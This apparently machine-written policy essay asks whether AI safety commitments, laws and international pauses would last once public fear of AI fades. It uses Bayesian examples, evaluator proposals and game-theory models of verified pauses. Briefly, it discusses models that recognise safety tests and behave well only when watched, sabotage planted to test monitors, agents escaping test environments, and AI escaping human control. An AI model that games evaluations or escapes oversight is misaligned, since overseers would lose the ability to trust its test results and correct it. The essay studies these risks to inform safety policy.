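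Anthropic's latest delay fits the premise less well. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted this. But one short delay at a time of general alarm is little evidence of what the company would do in a calm year. Amodei himself argued in June 2025 that companies might lose their incentive to disclose safety information as models became more powerful, so the law might have to require it, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

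Laws depend less directly on fear. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws remain in force until someone changes them, so legislators needed to be worried only long enough to pass them. Enforcement depends more on continued concern, because officials must find money and staff for it every year.

### Can fear fall while models improve?

Homeowners who bought insurance after a flood had mostly lost interest within nine years. Unlike floods, the danger from AI comes from its developers, who renew it with each new, more powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. New abilities like these could keep giving people reasons to worry, but they could also make people complacent, since someone who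 has seen ten powerful models released without a catastrophe may pay little attention to the eleventh.

AI companies would also keep competing for customers, and the United States and China for power, after the fear had gone. Governments were reluctant to slow down even when alarm was high. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the same proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

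### What else could hold them in place?

Most AI commitments are weak on the features that helped earlier ones survive. Few outsiders monitor them, companies have not yet built much around them, and competitors gain when one company keeps a promise that others don't. They also lack organised beneficiaries. People whom a safeguard saves from an engineered epidemic will never know it, so they are unlikely to campaign for the safeguard as American veterans did for their benefits.

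Some safeguards have uses besides safety. Protecting a model's weights from theft also stops competitors from copying the product, so companies would want to do it even if they thought AI was harmless. A pause commitment has no such use, and it is usually the most expensive promise a developer makes. The argument that commitments would be reversed is therefore strongest for pause commitments and other voluntary pledges, and weaker for security measures and for laws that continue by default, especially the European act, with its large fines.

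What would actually happen also depends on why people became less afraid. Four possibilities are worth considering separately.

### Alignment is solved

If researchers showed that they could make advanced models reliably do what their developers intend, and people with no stake in the conclusion agreed, companies would be right to drop their promises to pause until alignment improves. Biologists were similarly right to relax their rules after Asilomar.

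They would be wrong to drop everything else. An aligned model does what the people in charge of it want, and some of those people may want to build weapons. Safeguards against misuse would be as necessary as before, and protection against theft might matter more, because a stolen model could work just as reliably for the thief. OpenAI also argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

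The evidence might not apply to later models either, particularly if AI designed them in ways that people do not understand. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A company under commercial pressure might not wait for that knowledge. It would be tempted to treat a good result on this year's models as a general solution, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

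### Several years pass without an incident

A long quiet period would probably persuade many people that the danger had been exaggerated. How much it should persuade them depends on whether safeguards were in force at the time.

Suppose that someone starts by thinking it equally likely that the danger is serious and that it is not. With safeguards in force, she expects a year to pass without a major incident with probability 0.95 if the danger is serious and 0.99 if it is not. Three quiet years in a row then have a probability of 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 0.857, if it is serious, and 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or 0.970, if it is not. Her belief that the danger is serious should fall to

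0.857 / (0.857 + 0.970) = 47%.

Without safeguards, the probability of a quiet year if the danger was serious would have been lower, say 0.60. Three quiet years would then have a probability of 0.216, and her belief that the danger is serious should fall to 18%.

| Quiet years | Belief that the danger is serious, with safeguards | Belief without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 38% |
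| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | under 1% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but the difference between the columns shows how a danger held down by safeguards can look like one that is gone, as measles can look eradicated like smallpox. A legislator who forgets that safeguards were in force will read the right-hand column and conclude after three quiet years that the danger is probably small. With safeguards in force, it would take about 36 quiet years to justify that conclusion.

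Near misses would be better evidence of risk than the absence of disasters because they are more common. If agents break out of test environments every few months, a year without a catastrophe is not very reassuring. Three quiet years with weak models would also be little evidence that stronger models are safe.

Direct tests could be even more informative. Researchers could remove a model's safeguards inside a sealed computer network and give it chances to do harm, much as virologists tried to infect mice with altered bacteria. If a dangerous model would pass such a test 30% of the time and a safe one 90%, a pass should lower the belief in serious danger from 50% to 25%. But if a dangerous model could recognise the test and behave well, it might pass 80% of the time. A pass would then lower the belief only to 47%, the same effect as three quiet years.

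Researchers would therefore need tests that models cannot easily recognise, or ways to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They could also plant sabotage to see whether the company's monitors catch it. Tests like these should be able to reassure people as well as alarm them. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Amodei writes that an honest search for evidence could also find a lack of danger.

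### One side gains a decisive lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what would happen if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. They stress that this may not be technically possible. If it happened, rivals could not punish the United States for breaking a promise, just as the king's subjects could not punish him once the enemy army had left.

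A smaller lead could have the opposite effect on promises to slow down, as it does in Anthropic's current policy. A company or country that is safely ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but it may feel that it can't once that lead shrinks.

A leader might therefore keep its domestic safety rules while abandoning its promises to other countries. Patell and Guest worry that rivals who expected this might attack while they still could, so a promise of restraint has to be believable before the leader wins.

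### Attention shifts

People could also lose interest in AI safety without learning anything new. A war, a recession or a new political quarrel would be enough to distract them, so this may be the most likely of the four possibilities. Governments already turned from safety to growth in 2025, without any evidence that the danger had shrunk.

Voluntary commitments would probably decay as inspections did in the port town. A company would move its safety staff back to product work, interpret ambiguous rules leniently and stop replacing evaluators who left. The White House Accord, which has no deadlines or penalties, could lapse without anyone withdrawing. Laws would last longer, but agencies might stop enforcing them.

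American politicians may have only a short time to act. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterms, and that some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Trump has opposed broad restrictions, so a clash is likely. A permanent committee could matter despite its modest powers, because its members and staff would have a reason to keep asking about AI after the public stopped.

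### Evaluators and legislation

Embedded evaluators mainly help when companies leave commitments in place but stop applying them. But the arrangement is also voluntary, so a company that lost interest in safety could end it or restrict what the evaluators see.

According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI are already restricting evaluators. Both companies give them some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. That reason is understandable and would still apply if the companies were less worried about AI.

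Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. Each principle makes a different kind of reversal harder.

| Principle | What the law would require or allow | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Fading attention |
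| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unacceptable ones | Companies' lenient judgements of their own models |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give independent assessors roughly the access of an employee | Rules that nobody applies |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | Competition, since rivals must wait too |
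| Pacing | The government can block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Competition, and companies rewriting their own thresholds |

The waiting period is the easiest of these to evaluate because Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have modelled it. Lifland reports that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is experimenting with a voluntary 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Based on the model, Anthropic's postponement of training seems to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

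These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume the rule covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities might do less, because a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant.

A law based on the five principles would remove two of the main weaknesses of company pledges, because it would bind competitors and stay in force unless Congress repealed it. But the power to block models would matter only if officials used it, and they would need reliable ways to decide when. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If Congress passes a law before anyone can carry out its tests, companies may learn to treat the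 law as a formality.

### Limits that require proof

OpenAI said in a September 2026 statement that it will slow or stop developing a system when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Under such a rule, development continues until someone shows that it is too dangerous. OpenAI's newer proposal would reverse this by having companies agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

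The new rule could protect the commitment against both quiet years and inattention, because nobody may proceed until someone has shown that the safeguards are good enough, whereas under the September rule nothing stops if nobody looks for danger. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor the model, since monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

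The thresholds are hard to set. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from letting a model reason in steps. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Business Standard reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. OpenAI has also left open who would enforce it.

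*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the company's existing threshold for AI that does AI research similarly vague, because it does not define terms such as "several months". It suggests a more concrete trigger, under which development would halt once an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This threshold might be set at the wrong level, but everyone would know when a company had passed it.

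### Promises that would bind a winner

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to destroy them. They identify two problems. After gaining such a lead, a country might no longer care about consequences that deter it today. Its intentions might also change, because new leaders take office and power can change people.

Spending money to show good faith would not solve either problem. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 50 to the United States, and that an aggressive government would gain another 100 by later crushing its rivals. A peaceful government would spend up to 50 to reassure them, but an aggressive one would spend up to 150 to persuade them to wait, so rivals could not tell from a payment of 50 which kind of government they faced.

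A deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise could work better. If the deposit were worth more than 100, even an aggressive government would do better to keep the promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. Like an exit cost, this would give future leaders a reason to keep the promise whatever their own aims. But a country with very powerful AI might become so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, or so strong that it could take them back.

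A more ambitious approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the harmful action impossible. The United States could build AI that lacked the ability to help attack other countries, or that reliably refused to do so. This would address changes in both leadership and power. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that no secret model existed. Each model would also have to preserve the guarantee in the models it helped to build. Making an AI's goals permanent could itself be dangerous, since people might later find that they had chosen the wrong ones.

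These measures are more useful if rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. Making an attack on those rivals seem less likely may then be enough.

### A pause that both sides can check

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume improving its models.

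The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from these ideas as it catches up with a leader that has stopped, so if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to draw level. But both countries keep acquiring computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. If the follower started cheating after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause had lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

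Suppose a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. If it cheats and is caught in time, both race. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%, because at 32% the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

Inspectors have to work harder to maintain that 32% chance as the time available shrinks. A pause leaves each country 1.5 better off than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. In Gan's example, the required inspections exceed that limit once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

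| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Each side needs a month to respond after detecting cheating | 14.8 months |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot begin |

The more alike two countries are, the sooner the follower can catch up with the leader. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader and did not depend on the leader's ideas. In that case, a pause could begin only if inspections were cheaper.

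Gan keeps the governments' fears constant, but the same formulas can show what happens if those fears decline. In the example, governments see a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race and a 10% risk if both pause. If they came to see only a 30% risk in a race, and nothing else changed, the pause could last just under six months. At 20%, it could not begin. Cheaper inspections can therefore help a pause survive a modest fall in perceived danger, but probably not a large one.

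Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures don't predict how long a real pause would last. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that overtaking a paused leader, even temporarily, brings a decisive advantage. And while 32% is enough to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

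### Would the rules protect the companies that proposed them?

David Sacks warned that the companies' support for pacing might be a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic could face the same accusation over its June 2026 proposals, because strict rules might keep smaller competitors out.

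The proposals contain some protection against this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a start-up would not have to comply. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

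These answers only partly address the objection. The rules would start to apply to a company just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, and the leaders could shape the standards to suit their own methods. Sacks's suspicion is a good reason to have people outside the industry write the tests, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since companies that police themselves have even more control over the standards.

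Regulatory capture can also make a rule last. A large company that has already paid to comply may defend the rule because it burdens newcomers. The rule's survival would then be poor evidence that it still protected anyone else.

### Would slowing down at home be enough?

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would slow AI far too little. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Some politicians would go further than either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders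 have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Domestic rules could even increase the danger, according to Gan's model. One rule in the model, much like Amodei's waiting period, makes researchers use AI models that are several months old. When only the leading country adopts this rule, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, with the follower left out of the calculation. But the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most near the end, when AI systems are very dangerous and the follower can catch up.

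These results depend on very pessimistic assumptions about risk, and a different rule did better. When the leader could use only 5% of its computing power to improve its models and gave 25% to safety research, the global risk fell to 41%. The objection is therefore a reason to choose domestic rules carefully and keep negotiating with China, but not to wait for an agreement before acting. The AI Futures Project itself suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic regulation might be a good place to start. Evaluators and inspectors who gained experience at home could also make a later agreement easier to verify.

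### Could resilience do more?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should rely less on controlling AI models and more on withstanding harm from them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so safeguards at a few companies would leave many other sources of danger. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want regulators and other institutions to reform so they can keep up. RAND (2026) likewise proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

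Investments in resilience would still be useful even if AI proved less dangerous than people feared. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from human hackers as well as from AI, and a laboratory that detects new diseases quickly helps in any epidemic. The people who benefit from these investments would therefore have other reasons to defend them once alarm about AI fades.

But they can still be neglected. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because restrictions on AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. Governments that won't pay while they are worried are unlikely to start once the worry fades. Resilience would also be a poor substitute for careful development if a model became powerful enough to defeat the defences. Kapoor and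 colleagues don't propose it as the only defence, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

### An expiry date or a review?

Safety rules could also outlast the danger. According to Lawfare, many American proposals treat AI as a static technology, although their definitions may not fit future models. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes company safety policies as early attempts that developers should revise as they learn more. But a company that can improve its policy can also weaken it, so the important question is what should trigger a change.

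A sunset clause would remove outdated rules, but it would be risky after a quiet period. After three years without an incident, for example, legislators might let safeguards expire because they put the probability of serious danger at 18% when the evidence justified 47%.

Tying the end of a rule to evidence avoids this problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt with no fixed end date, which would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. But nobody may ever be able to prove that advanced AI is safe, and opponents of AI could always demand more proof. Many supporters of pacing want something less open-ended. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the other signatories he knows have a temporary slowdown in mind.

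The review described earlier, which leaves a rule in force unless people vote to end it, would be a compromise. Anthropic's June framework already proposes yearly reviews of which companies the rules should cover. In a similar review of the safeguards, reviewers could state in advance which test results would justify relaxing them, and pay people outside the companies to run the tests. The reviewers could then relax one safeguard at a time, starting with the models researchers understood best. A company that wanted to drop its protection against biological misuse, for example, would have to show that the unprotected model gave novices no substantial help, and a year without an attack would not be enough.

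An international pause might need both a review and an end date. In Gan's example, the agreement becomes harder to enforce every month because cheating gets faster, even if both countries remain just as afraid. If they waited indefinitely for proof of safety, the pause could collapse in secret. It might be better for the two governments to set a date by which they would either strengthen inspections or restart development together under stricter safety rules.
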